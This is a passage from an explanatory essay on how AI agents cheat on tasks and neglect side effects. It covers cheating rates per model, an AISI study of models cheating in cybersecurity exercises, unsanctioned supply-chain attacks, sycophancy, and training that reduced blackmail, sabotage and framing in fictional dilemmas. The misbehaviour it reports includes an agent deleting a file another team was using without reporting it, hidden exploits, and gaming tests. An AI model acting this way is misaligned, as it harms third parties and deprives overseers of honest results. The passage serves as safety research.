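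Cheating and short-sightedness overlap but are not the same. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. This is cheating by Gray Swan's definition, and it is also a neglected side effect. But an agent that hides an exploit across several submissions is cheating with foresight, and an agent that adds another branch to a function that is already too complex is being short-sighted without breaking any rule.

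| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Newer models cheated less in two of these families. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models, which ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Gemini comparison is weaker because Flash is Google's faster, cheaper line, so the difference could come from the type of model as well as the generation.

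Differences of a few points mean little, because a single scenario in which a model always cheats adds four points to its score, and the error range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between OpenAI's models and Grok 4.7 is far too wide to be noise. Grok is capable enough to rank first on Snorkel AI's insurance underwriting test, so its cheating rate probably comes from how its developer trained it, though Gray Swan's figures can't show which part of the training was responsible.

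*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, supports that reading. In July 2026 the institute compared five models on cybersecurity exercises in which they had to find a hidden string of characters without leaving the permitted area. All five sometimes tried to cheat, and the rate neither rose nor fell with capability. The institute concluded that training methods substantially affect this behaviour. Its automatic monitor misses some cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

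Some of those models reasoned about whether an action would be cheating and then took it, so a lack of foresight was not the problem. The institute also warns that the harm could grow even if the rate stays the same, because a more capable model can find exploits that are more damaging and harder to detect.

A model can also look better or worse than its predecessor depending on the test. GPT-6 Astra did less damage than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's office tasks, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra attacked outside parties more often than Sol.

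There is too little evidence to tell whether sycophancy falls as models become more capable. Gray Swan reports a sycophancy rate of 17.0% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, but this is only a baseline for judging its successors. It can't be compared with Cheng and colleagues' results for earlier models because the two tests measure different things. For a useful comparison, researchers would need to ask several generations of one developer's models the same questions and grade the answers in the same way. They would also need to check whether the advice served people well, since a model can learn to avoid obvious praise and still tell users what they want to hear.

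### Whether training on reasons carries over

Developers can't write a test for every consequence an agent might neglect, so they need good behaviour to carry over to situations the agent wasn't trained on. OpenAI's early training on users' edits carried over poorly even to a closely related test. Kutasov and colleagues studied this kind of generalisation in a more serious setting and found that it depends heavily on what the training examples contain.

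The experiments mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, using three fictional dilemmas in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage a rival's research or frame somebody for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases. The first round of training used about 10,000 examples of very similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, and it reduced misbehaviour only to 15%.

They then produced new examples with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its ethics and values, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant again resisted the temptation in these examples, but now it tended to explain why. Training on the best version reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data reduced it to about 1%.

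In the most interesting training examples, which looked nothing like the test, a user faced the dilemma and asked Claude for advice, so the model took no actions of its own. Training on these examples did as well on the test as training on the largest set of look-alike dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The model also behaved better in a separate automated audit of many other situations. Training on look-alike dilemmas had improved the test results without improving behavior in such audits. That outcome is worse for a developer because the test no longer reveals the problem.

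Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour, but their evidence doesn't fully show why. In the advice examples, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Rewriting probably improved the answers in several ways, including their judgement and tone as well as their explanations.

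Anthropic has applied the same idea earlier in training. Its researchers propose training a model on varied documents that explain what its specification says and why, before showing it examples of the desired conduct. Examples alone can fit more than one principle, so they don't establish which one the model should learn.

Another of Kutasov and colleagues' findings bears on the argument that the fault will persist. They trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, and the improvement survived later reinforcement learning. Training on a score that leaves something out therefore doesn't necessarily weaken a model's concern for it. One would expect this when acting on the concern barely reduces the model's reward. The finding is less reassuring about cases like the quick patch, where acting on the concern lowers the score.

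None of these tests measured short-sightedness. Declining to blackmail an engineer requires a model to resist a temptation built into the scenario, whereas a coding agent may leave messy code without facing any temptation. The obvious next experiment is to train a model to advise people on decisions whose costs arrive later or fall on somebody else, such as whether to postpone repairs or how to hand a project to a colleague. Researchers could then give that model and an otherwise identical one the same sequences of coding tasks, at the same effort and with the same prompt, and compare how easy their code is to build on.
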